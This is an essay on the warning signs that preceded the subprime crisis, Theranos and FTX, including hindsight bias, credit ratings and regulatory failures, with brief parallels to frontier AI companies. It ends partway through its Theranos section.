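# Warning signs regulators missed before subprime, Theranos and FTX, and their counterparts in frontier AI

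## What counts as a warning sign

Subprime mortgage lending in the United States, the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX all collapsed between 2007 and 2022. In each case, some people had evidence of trouble well before the collapse, and regulators had part of it. Similar evidence now exists about the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. How worrying it is depends partly on how informative the earlier evidence was before anyone knew the outcome.

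Subprime loans are mortgages to borrowers whom lenders would once have turned away, usually because of poor credit histories or small down payments. In the early and mid-2000s, lenders funded these loans by pooling them and selling claims on the pools to investors (Duca, *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*). By 2006 they were making $600 billion of subprime loans a year, 23.5% of all new mortgage lending, according to *Graphics*, a set of charts from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. While house prices were rising, borrowers who could not make their payments could sell at a gain or borrow more. Once prices peaked, they could do neither. New Century Financial, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the commission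 counted 26 million people who were out of work or could not find enough of it, four million foreclosures and $11 trillion of lost household wealth. Estimates of the lost economic output run from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013).

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a drop from a finger instead of a vial from a vein. The company's own device, the Edison, ran only twelve kinds of test. Theranos ran its other tests on other manufacturers' machines, and investors testified that Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, had led them to believe otherwise. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court opinion that upheld both of their fraud convictions, sets out these facts. Press reports exposed the company's problems in late 2015. In September 2018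 Theranos wrote to its stockholders that it would dissolve and that they would receive nothing (Theranos, 2018). Investors lost nearly $1 billion, according to *Scandal-Ridden Theranos To Formally Dissolve Following Failed Bid* (KFF Health News, 2018). Holmes was sentenced to 11 years and 3 months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months (Justice Department, *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*).

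FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw more money than FTX could pay out, and the company filed for bankruptcy within days. The collapse wiped out the $16 billion fortune of its former chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, according to NPR's *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to 11 years in prison for Theranos fraud* (2022), though that fortune existed largely on paper. Judge Lewis Kaplan put customers' losses, which mattered more, at $8 billion when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in March 2024.

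A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Training such a model takes very large amounts of computing power, which the developer must pay for before the model earns anything. The companies sell access to their models through chat applications and to other businesses. They may also use models internally that they have not released to the public. None of the three has collapsed, so anyone who compares them with Theranos or FTX must judge the signs without knowing the outcome.

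### Who knew, when, and what they could do

A warning sign is information available before a failure that gave reason to think the failure was more likely. Whether a piece of information counts, and for whom, depends on who had it, when they had it, and whether they could act on it. The evidence Nguyen summarises from the Theranos trials shows that these factors differed from person to person.

| Information | Who had it | When | Could they act? |
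|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos gave evasive answers to technical questions | The drug company Pfizer | 2008 | Yes: Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos afterwards |
| The Edison kept failing quality checks | Laboratory staff, who told Holmes and Balwani | While the laboratory was testing patients | Staff could report it; Holmes and Balwani could have stopped the tests and dismissed the reports |
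| Theranos had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week | Balwani and Holmes | November 2013 | Yes, but investors did not know |
| Laboratory failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy" | The federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories | Late 2015 | Yes: it had the power to inspect and sanction |

The cash figure shows why the first question matters. A company spending $2 million a week would use up $15 million in less than eight weeks, which is a very strong sign of financial trouble. Yet one investor who bought in 2014 had documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, and another testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him of $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. These investors could not see the cash shortage. They could have noticed that Theranos shares did not trade on any public market and that they had little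 way to check the claims themselves, but these were weaker signs.

With subprime lending, the harder question is whether the people in charge could act. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Federal Reserve "the one entity empowered" to set prudent mortgage-lending standards and faulted it for not doing so. On that account, the Federal Reserve had both the information and the power to act. Duca offers a partial defence, noting that many of the gauges of loan quality available at the time came from ordinary mortgages and were a poor guide to the new products. An official could have a great deal of data about subprime loans and still lack a measure of their risk.

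It also matters which outcome a sign points to. Evidence that house prices would fall was not yet evidence that Lehman would fail. By the commission's own account, there was at least a debate about a housing bubble before the crisis, but senior officials did not see that a burst bubble could threaten the whole financial system.

### Base rates, false alarms and lead time

A base rate is how often failure occurs in the group a company belongs to, and it is the starting estimate before considering anything particular to that company. If fraud is rare among medical start-ups, most companies showing a sign that doubles the odds of fraud will still be honest. The base rate depends on both the group and the kind of failure chosen. Many start-ups run out of money, but few turn out to be frauds. Legal experts whom NPR interviewed called the Theranos case exceptional, while others asked why men whose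 start-ups had failed after unrealised promises never faced criminal charges. Grand promises that come to nothing may help predict whether a start-up will survive, but they are much weaker evidence that it is lying.

A false alarm is a warning sign at a company or system that did not fail. Many private companies refuse to let outsiders examine their technology because they fear competitors, and most of them are not hiding technology that does not work. A regulator who acts on every false alarm will close or delay sound businesses, and people will probably stop listening after a while.

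Lead time is the time between a sign becoming available and the failure. Pfizer's doubts about Theranos came about seven years before the press reports on the company. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators kept rating institutions as safe and sound while troubles mounted, and often downgraded them just before they collapsed. Those late downgrades were accurate but came too late to be of much use. A sign is most useful when it is both reliable and early, but early signs tend to be less reliable because evidence usually gets stronger as the failure approaches.

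### Hindsight

Anyone who reviews the record of a collapse already knows how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how that knowledge affects judgement in experiments published in 1975. A medical journal later reprinted the paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that said which outcome had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British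 won. The average estimate for a Gurka victory, which did not happen, was 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff made this comparison 24 times across several events and groups of students. Every time, students rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. This result bears most directly on warning signs, because the rating of the same fact depended on what students believed about the ending. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group, students who were given no ending rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

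Telling people to ignore the outcome made little difference. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Fischhoff called this effect "creeping determinism". It is now usually called hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

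Later work leaves the size of hindsight bias in doubt. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect (0.60 standard deviations) and the other two did not. One of those two, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though an exploratory pooling of all its comparisons leaned slightly in Fischhoff's direction (0.12). Critics of the regulators should therefore expect hindsight to distort their own judgement to some uncertain degree. Criticism made afterwards can still be valid. Fischhoff allowed that an outcome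 can teach something real, for instance to someone who has seen several similar cases and learns how one more turned out.

### A fair comparison

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. A study of failed companies should therefore judge people only by the evidence they had at the time. For example, the federal inspection of Theranos in late 2015 cannot count against investors who bought shares in 2013 and 2014.

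Memories need to be interpreted as carefully as inspections. In 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. A 2013 email recording a worry is therefore better evidence than 2021 testimony about having had one, even if the witness is honest.

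A second safeguard is to look for companies that showed the same signs and survived, and to count them. People study subprime lending, Theranos and FTX because they failed. If one looks only at failures, any trait they share will seem to predict failure, even one that is just as common among companies that did well. This problem would remain even without hindsight bias. Finding the survivors is laborious because they seldom attract an inquiry with the power to demand internal emails, so false alarms are less well documented.

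### Two ways an AI company can fail

For an AI company, "failure" can mean financial collapse or serious harm caused by its systems. In a financial collapse, the company can no longer pay its debts or raise new money, and investors, lenders and perhaps customers lose what they put in. Its systems can cause serious harm because someone misuses a model, the model malfunctions, or it acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop.

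A company could go bankrupt with models that never hurt anyone, and a very profitable one could release a system that does great damage, so a sign of one problem need not be a sign of the other. Heavy borrowing against uncertain revenue is a warning sign for bankruptcy, while staff ignoring alerts about a model's behaviour is a warning sign for harm. Each problem can also contribute to the other, as when a shortage of money leads a company to cut its testing, but that causal link needs its own evidence.

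Theranos harmed both investors, who lost their money, and patients, one of whom received a false positive on an HIV test. On much of the same evidence, the jury at Holmes's trial convicted her on four counts concerning investors and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients.

Base rates are also harder to estimate for frontier AI than for bankruptcy. There are centuries of bankruptcies to draw on, though people can disagree about which of those companies resemble an AI developer. Frontier AI systems have existed for only a few years, so there is hardly any record of how often they cause grave harm. Estimates of that risk have to rely far more on reasoning about how the systems work, and on smaller incidents, than on counting past cases.

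### The signs to follow

Five kinds of sign recur in the historical cases and have counterparts at AI companies.

A company is opaque when outsiders cannot check what it says about itself. Before 2008, short-term lending markets were opaque, as were the obligations that banks kept off their balance sheets. At Theranos, Holmes and Balwani misled visitors, who watched a device that appeared to test their blood while staff ran some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines elsewhere. Opacity is common and often innocent, so it is a weak warning sign on its own, but it makes every other sign harder to see.

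Weak or conflicted audits are outside checks that provide little real scrutiny. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission judged that major investors relied on the ratings blindly. At Theranos, Holmes put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about the device, and investors took the reports for independent validation. In AI, the strength of this kind of check depends on how freely outside evaluators, the organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, can investigate and publish their findings.

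Incentives are rewards that make people inside a company, or those who judge it, prefer not to see a problem. The commission found pay systems that rewarded quick deals at every level from the boardroom to the mortgage broker. Almost every business has incentives like these, so they are a useful warning sign only when nothing counteracts them.

Insiders are best placed to see problems. Theranos staff told Holmes and Balwani about unreliable results as they occurred. But every company has unhappy employees, so an insider's warning is stronger evidence when it is specific, was made before the trouble became public, and came from several people independently.

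A regulatory gap is an activity that no regulator clearly has both the power and the duty to examine. Much of the lending outside ordinary banks fell into one before 2008. The commission still held regulators responsible, because in many areas they had ample power and chose not to use it, and where they lacked authority they could have asked for it. From outside, a gap and an unused power can look the same, because in both cases nobody intervenes. Closing a gap takes new law, but when a power goes unused, whoever holds it needs to explain why.

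## Subprime mortgages: what the loan data showed

Subprime lenders recorded each borrower's income, credit score and down payment, banks hired firms to check samples of the loans, and federal examiners spent tens of thousands of hours at the largest savings bank. Some of them saw loan quality falling years before the subprime market collapsed in 2007. Their evidence had little effect, partly because of how banks turned loans to people with poor credit into securities with the highest credit rating.

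### From a risky loan to a triple-A security

Well before the subprime boom, lenders, often working through independent brokers, normally sold loans soon after making them. By 1998 they were selling 64% of their new mortgages to institutions that packaged them for investors, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010). A sale gave the lender fresh cash and passed on most of the risk that the borrower would stop paying, so the lender had less reason to care whether the borrower could repay. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the commission that a good loan had once been "one that pays" and had become "one that could be sold" (*The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report).

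In a process called securitisation, banks such as Lehman Brothers and Goldman Sachs bought thousands of loans and put them into a separate legal entity, which passed the borrowers' payments on to investors. The bank divided the investors' claims into ranked slices, called tranches. Losses from unpaid loans fell on the bottom tranche until nothing was left of it, then on the next one up. Investors in the top tranche accepted a lower interest rate because they would be the last to lose money.

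A rating agency then graded each slice on the scale it used for company bonds, with triple-A at the top. The three main agencies were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Few investors could examine thousands of mortgages themselves. Lewis Ranieri, a pioneer of the market, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when policymakers asked him how anyone would know what they were buying, one answer was "it had to have a rating". Banks and insurers could also hold less capital against highly rated securities. In a typical subprime deal, the agencies rated at least 80% of the value triple-A.

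*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show how risky loans can produce safe securities. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the two and sells two claims of $1 each. The senior claim pays unless both bonds default, and the junior claim pays only if neither does.

If each of the two bonds has a 10% chance of default and the defaults are independent, both default with probability 0.10 × 0.10, so the senior claim fails 1% of the time. The junior claim fails whenever at least one bond defaults, which happens 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%, of the time.

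If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, so slicing makes neither claim safer than the bonds themselves. Between these extremes, the result depends on the default correlation ρ, which is 0 when defaults are independent and 1 when the bonds always default together. If each bond defaults with probability p, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p), which here is 1% + 9% × ρ.

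| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two failure rates always add up to 20%, because slicing moves risk from senior investors to junior ones without reducing the total. An agency's figure for the senior investor's risk depends on its estimates of the default rate and the correlation between defaults. If it assumes a default rate of 10% and no correlation, but the true figures are 20% and 0.2, the senior claim fails 7.2% of the time, about seven times as often as the agency expected.

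Banks could repeat the process by buying lower slices of many mortgage pools, combining them into a new pool and slicing that, which produced a kind of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years. The middle slice of each pool earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they combined the 40 middle slices and sliced them again, even the middle slice of the new pool earned a triple-A. When they raised the default rate of the original bonds to 10%, the top slices of the original pools lost almost none of their expected value, but the twice-sliced triple-A security lost half.

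Mortgages were poorly suited to this method. Many of the loans in a pool came from the same regions and years, and nearly all depended on house prices, so a broad fall in prices would raise defaults everywhere at once. Large-scale subprime lending was also recent, so the agencies had little data on how such loans performed when prices fell. A modest decline in loan quality could therefore badly damage securities that investors considered almost risk-free.

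### Signs of falling loan quality

The signs below reached different people at different times. The last column gives the time from each sign to New Century's bankruptcy filing in April 2007. Underwriting means the checks a lender makes before granting a loan.

| Sign | Available from | Who held it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisers complained that lenders pressed them to inflate house values | December 2000 | Petition signers, later federal officials | Over six years |
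| Examiners found underwriting at Washington Mutual less than satisfactory | 2003 | The bank and its federal regulator | About four years |
| The head of Countrywide wrote that loan quality was deteriorating | September 2004 | Countrywide executives | Two and a half years |
| The FBI warned of a possible epidemic of mortgage fraud | September 2004 | The public | Two and a half years |
| Most subprime loans had little or no proof of income | 2005 | Lenders, banks and rating agencies | About two years |
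| Staff at S&P wrote of rampant fraud in the industry | August 2006 | S&P | Eight months |
| Over a quarter of sampled loans failed review | 2006 to mid-2007 | The reviewing firm and its client banks | About a year at most |

Loans with little or no proof of income rose from 28.5% of subprime loans in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006, according to *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011). Interest-only loans, where the borrower initially repaid none of the sum borrowed, rose from none to 37.8% in 2005 before falling. Between 2001 and 2006, the average loan barely changed as a share of the home's value, from 84.0% to 83.4%, and borrowers' debt payments rose only from 39.7% to 42.4% of their income. These two figures were less reassuring than they could reasonably have seemed, because the first relied on an appraiser's estimate of the home's value and the second, for half the loans, relied on an income the lender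 had not properly checked.

Appraisers had been complaining about the estimates since 2000. Black (2010) told the commission that in December of that year they began a petition to the executive director of the Appraisal Subcommittee, a federal body that monitors how states regulate appraisers, and collected 11,000 signatures. According to New Economic Perspectives' *Two Sentences that Explain the Crisis* (2013), which quotes the commission's report, the signers accused lenders of "blacklisting honest appraisers" and giving the work to those who would hit the desired price. This was an early and specific warning from people with direct knowledge. The signers also had a commercial grievance, since they were losing work to more obliging competitors, and a petition is weaker evidence than 11,000 separate complaints. But a regulator could have tested the claim by comparing appraisals with later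 sale prices.

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who led the FBI's criminal investigations, told reporters that mortgage fraud could become an "epidemic" and compared the possible damage to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud grew twenty-fold between 1996 and 2005, though some of that growth may reflect more lending and better reporting. In November 2006 the Treasury's financial crimes unit published an assessment of mortgage fraud based on such reports (cited in testimony by Fulmer, 2010).

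Executives saw the decline too. Angelo Mozilo, who ran Countrywide, then one of the largest mortgage lenders in the country, wrote to colleagues on 1 September 2004 about a "clear deterioration in the credit quality" of loans across the industry, in a letter quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. He also warned that option adjustable-rate mortgages (option ARMs), which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and added the shortfall to their debt, could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe". Countrywide kept making them. The chief executive of Wells Fargo, a large competitor, told the commission that it had lost business by refusing to offer option ARMs, although it made many other high-risk loans.

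*Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2011) compared subprime loans made in different years, adjusting for borrowers' credit, loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices. After that adjustment, loan quality fell for six years in a row before the crisis. House prices rose rapidly between 2003 and 2005, which hid the decline because struggling borrowers could sell or refinance. The paper concluded that the problem was detectable well before 2007.

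They did their analysis after the crash, so it may reflect hindsight, but examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal regulator of savings banks, made the same point at the time. In a 2005 report to Washington Mutual (WaMu), the examiners wrote that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk". The Treasury's inspector general quoted the line to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010).

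Research by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) suggests one reason for the decline. Loans to borrowers with a credit score of 620 or more were easier to sell for securitisation than loans to borrowers just below that line. A borrower who scores 621 is, if anything, a slightly better credit risk than one who scores 619. Yet among loans with little documentation, those just above the line defaulted more often. Coffee puts the difference at 20% between loans that lenders securitised and similar ones they did not. Keys and colleagues inferred that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

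Bubb and Kaufman later disputed the inference. They argued that lenders took 620 from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, and used it to decide how closely to examine an applicant. If so, securitisation did not cause the jump in defaults at 620. Either way, regulators could not have used the original study as a warning, because they did not have it when the loans were being made.

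The most direct evidence came from Clayton Holdings, a company that banks paid to review samples of loans before buying them. *Wall Street Knew 28% of the Loans Behind Mortgage Backed Securities*, a summary by an investors' law firm, reports that 54% of the loans Clayton reviewed in 2006 and the first half of 2007 met the lender's guidelines and 28% failed outright. The rest fell short but had other strengths that made up for it. The banks accepted about 40% of the failing loans anyway, or 11% of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

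The loans nobody reviewed may have mattered more than the failing loans that banks knowingly accepted. Suppose a bank buys a pool of 1,000 loans and has Clayton review 100. Clayton fails 28, of which the bank rejects 17 and accepts 11 through waivers. If the sample is typical, the bank also buys another 252 failing loans among the 900 unreviewed ones. This estimate is too high if the bank chose the riskiest-looking loans for review, as banks sometimes did. A loan that fails a guideline also won't necessarily default. Clayton complained that analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

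Each bank had the results for its own purchases, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that investors were not fully informed about the quality of the loans. Keith Johnson told the commission that he had been acting president of Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime lender, before he became president of Clayton in May 2006. He testified that Clayton had shown its data to the rating agencies and that none of them used it. He thought that any agency that used the data when the others did not would have lost business.

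### Why the ratings stayed high

Until the 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings. Photocopiers then made it easy to share a rating without paying, and the agencies began charging the issuers instead, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*. This gave the agencies a reason to please the companies whose securities they graded.

The agencies had faced that conflict for decades and had still rated company bonds reasonably well. Coffee argues that mortgage securities made the conflict much worse because there were so few customers. No single company had accounted for more than 1% of an agency's bond business. In 2007, six banks underwrote over half of all mortgage-backed securities and twelve underwrote more than 80%, so one unhappy bank could take away a large share of an agency's income. A former managing director at Moody's testified that managers there understood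 they could lose their jobs over even a small drop in market share.

The combined revenue of the three rating agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex securities, according to the chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. By 2006 Moody's was earning 44% of its revenue from these securities and 32% from corporate bonds. In August 2006 an S&P employee wrote in an email, which the subcommittee later released, that colleagues had become so dependent on their biggest customers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". The same month another wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud", according to the subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

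Emails show that some staff had doubts and felt pressure, but not how much the pressure changed the ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) tested this with the ratings themselves. Slices that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers approached several agencies and hired whichever offered the best grade.

Ratings on mortgage securities fell abruptly. In August 2006, Moody's and S&P gave triple-A to the safest slice of a Goldman Sachs pool of second mortgages to subprime borrowers. Moody's cut it to the lowest investment grade a year later and to junk in December 2007 (The New York Times, 2008). Moody's had given triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of them were eventually downgraded, according to the commission's figures in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Coval and colleagues report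 that, among securities built from slices of other securities, 27 of the 30 triple-A slices that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell to junk.

A downgrade is a change in a rating agency's opinion, and many downgraded slices still paid most of what they owed. But the Senate subcommittee found that the downgrades shocked the markets, forced some holders to sell and helped bring down the market for subprime securities. An agency that had waited too long to lower its ratings could therefore set off a crash by correcting them, which made further delay more tempting.

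Congress addressed the conflict in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the rating agencies, more power over their internal controls. It also required the SEC to study other ways of paying for ratings, including having an independent body assign each new security to an agency at random. The SEC held a discussion of the options in 2013, but by 2016 it had neither endorsed a different business model nor introduced random assignment, according to Brookings, and issuers went on choosing and paying their raters. To settle claims by the Justice Department and state governments over their earlier conduct, S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

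The arrangement is hard to replace. Coffee favours separating the issuer's payment from its choice of agency. He doubts that more competition would help, because competing agencies may relax their standards to win customers. He adds that investors have conflicts of interest too, because many fund managers wanted high ratings so they could hold riskier securities that paid more interest.

### What the regulators did

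The Federal Reserve had the broadest power. Since 1994 the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act had allowed it to prohibit unfair or deceptive practices by any mortgage lender, including lenders that no federal agency inspected. In December 2001 it widened its rules on high-cost loans, and its staff expected the changes to bring up to 38% of subprime lending under the rules. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay just outside the rules, which covered only about 1%, according to the commission. The Federal Reserve did not adopt rules for the wider subprime market until July 2008, after that market had largely disappeared.

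Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, gave a speech on predatory lending in March 2001 that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that around 2000 he had privately urged the chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the consumer-lending companies that banking groups owned. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. Greenspan later argued that auditing so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort, with doubtful results, and could have reduced the supply of credit to subprime borrowers.

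Gramlich's inspections would probably have caught some abuses early, but a regulatory gap would have left out independent lenders such as New Century. The Federal Reserve did, however, have the authority to write rules for all lenders, and it made little use of that power.

Some states, including North Carolina and Georgia, passed laws against predatory lending. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, declared that many such laws did not apply to those banks. The OTS had already taken a similar position for savings banks. A section heading in *The Mortgage Machine* quotes a regulator on the appeal of a federal charter: "Immunity from many state laws is a significant benefit". The OCC maintained that national banks needed uniform rules and that it supervised them closely.

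The federal override of state lending laws did not apply to independent lenders, which made many of the worst loans, so it cannot explain the boom by itself. Its main harm was to block some of the regulators who had noticed the problem and were willing to act. Congress narrowed the override in 2010.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had the best information. Washington Mutual (WaMu), which had $307 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, was the largest bank the OTS supervised. In 2005 WaMu shifted from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards subprime loans and option ARMs. It estimated that option ARMs earned more than eight times the profit margin of government-backed loans. Borrowers supplied no proof of income for 73% of these option ARMs and half of WaMu's subprime loans. Independent brokers brought in much of the business, and in 2007 WaMu had 14 employees overseeing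 more than 34,000 brokers.

According to Thorson, OTS examiners criticised WaMu's underwriting and risk controls from at least 2003 and increased the time they spent on the bank from 17,285 hours that year to over 31,000 in 2007. Yet the OTS rated WaMu a 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007, on the five-point scale that bank regulators use, where 1 is best. It cut the rating to 3 in February 2008 and to 4 on 18 September, a week before it closed the bank. The OTS took no enforcement action over WaMu's safety until 2008, and Thorson called the two actions it then took very weak.

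Part of the explanation is that the OTS let WaMu report on its own progress. According to the Senate subcommittee's chapter on the OTS, the agency accepted management's assurances that the problems would be fixed and relied largely on WaMu's internal database to track whether they had been, which was unusual for the agency. Examiners also saw that the loans were performing steadily. In the same 2005 report, they described loan quality as stable and underwriting as less than satisfactory. Strict action would have meant telling a profitable bank to give up profitable lending because of losses that had not yet appeared.

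The OTS also relied on WaMu for part of its funding. It charged fees to the banks it supervised, and WaMu paid at least $30 million a year, 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The agency's director, John Reich, called WaMu his "biggest constituent", according to The Nation's *Regulators Who Ignored WaMu’s Predatory Lending*. The Senate subcommittee found that the OTS also resisted, and at times impeded, efforts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to examine WaMu.

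Banks could also change regulators. In 2007 Countrywide moved from the OCC to the OTS, and Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that it did so to escape scrutiny. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that both agencies hesitated to act against banks that might leave and take their fees with them. The rating agencies had the same weakness, but here public bodies were competing for customers. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

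It is hard to say how much the fees mattered. Thorson's office reviewed 18 failed institutions under the OTS and the OCC and found that examiners had frequently identified the problems early but done too little about them. The reviews covered only failures, so they cannot show how often such criticism was a false alarm. WaMu's failure also had other causes. Customers withdrew $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman's collapse, which might have caused a sounder bank to fail.

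### Did the insiders believe it?

Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that most industry insiders were honestly wrong about house prices. They dispute the view, which the emails and loan reviews seem to support, that insiders knew a crash was coming and carried on because they were paid to. Their strongest evidence is an August 2005 forecast by analysts at Lehman Brothers, who estimated losses on subprime securities under several paths for house prices. The analysts expected losses of about 17% if prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They understood quite well how badly the loans would do in such a slump, but wrongly gave it only a 5% chance.

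*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compared the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked in securitisation with those of lawyers and of financial analysts who covered other industries. If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold houses or put off buying them. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more. This is good evidence against the idea that many insiders secretly knew a crash was coming, though people also buy homes to live in, and the sample left out brokers, loan officers and chief executives.

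Lenders who kept their loans also fit this reading. Golden West, a California savings bank, specialised in option ARMs and held them on its own books, so it had a strong reason to be careful. It simulated how the loans would perform if house prices fell, and its former head told the commission that for 25 years they behaved as the simulations predicted. Wachovia bought the bank in 2006, and losses on those loans soared when the housing market turned. WaMu held about $59 billion of option ARMs on its own balance sheet at the end of 2007, which would be odd if it expected them to fail.

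Raymond McDaniel, chief executive of Moody's, defended the ratings in a similar way. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* he told senators that the 2006 loans had at first performed much like subprime loans in the 2001 recession. He said it became clear that they might do worse only with data from the second quarter of 2007. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the comparison was weak. House prices kept rising through the 2001 recession, so the performance of loans then gave little indication of what would happen when prices fell.

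A banker could sincerely expect house prices to keep rising and still knowingly buy loans that had failed Clayton's review, because rising prices would cover the defaults. That optimism explains why banks kept so much of the risk, but it does not excuse leaving investors uninformed about the failures. It is also a poor defence for regulators, who did not need to predict a fall in house prices to act. They could have asked each lender how much it would lose if prices fell, a question Lehman's analysts had answered in 2005, and required it to hold enough capital to survive.

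## Theranos: a blood-testing company between two regulators

Washington Mutual's regulator had years of evidence and the power to act on it. At Theranos, two federal agencies each had power over part of the business, and for about two years neither looked closely at the part that did not work. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) inspected laboratories, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed medical devices before manufacturers could sell them. Because Theranos built its own device and used it only in its own laboratory, the device avoided the FDA's usual review, and CMS was left to find any faults after patient testing had begun.

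### What Theranos sold and how it ran the tests

Theranos began selling finger-prick blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013, promoting them as fast, accurate and cheap. Staff collected the blood in a tiny tube called a nanotainer and sent it to a laboratory in California. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the final version of the appeals court ruling on the fraud convictions, Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests, but its own device, the Edison, ran only twelve of them. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the company ran the vast majority of patient tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

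Small samples caused problems on both kinds of machine. Squeezing blood from a fingertip can burst red blood cells, and their contents interfere with many measurements. Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the laboratory, testified that this happened more often with Theranos's finger samples than with blood from a vein. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that staff also diluted the drops so that machines built for larger samples could process them. Dilution magnifies errors because the laboratory has to scale the reading back up.

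Walgreens reduced the number of stores due to offer Theranos's service, partly because a high share of customers were giving blood through an ordinary needle. Holmes and Balwani kept telling investors that the partnership was growing.

### The gap between CMS and the FDA

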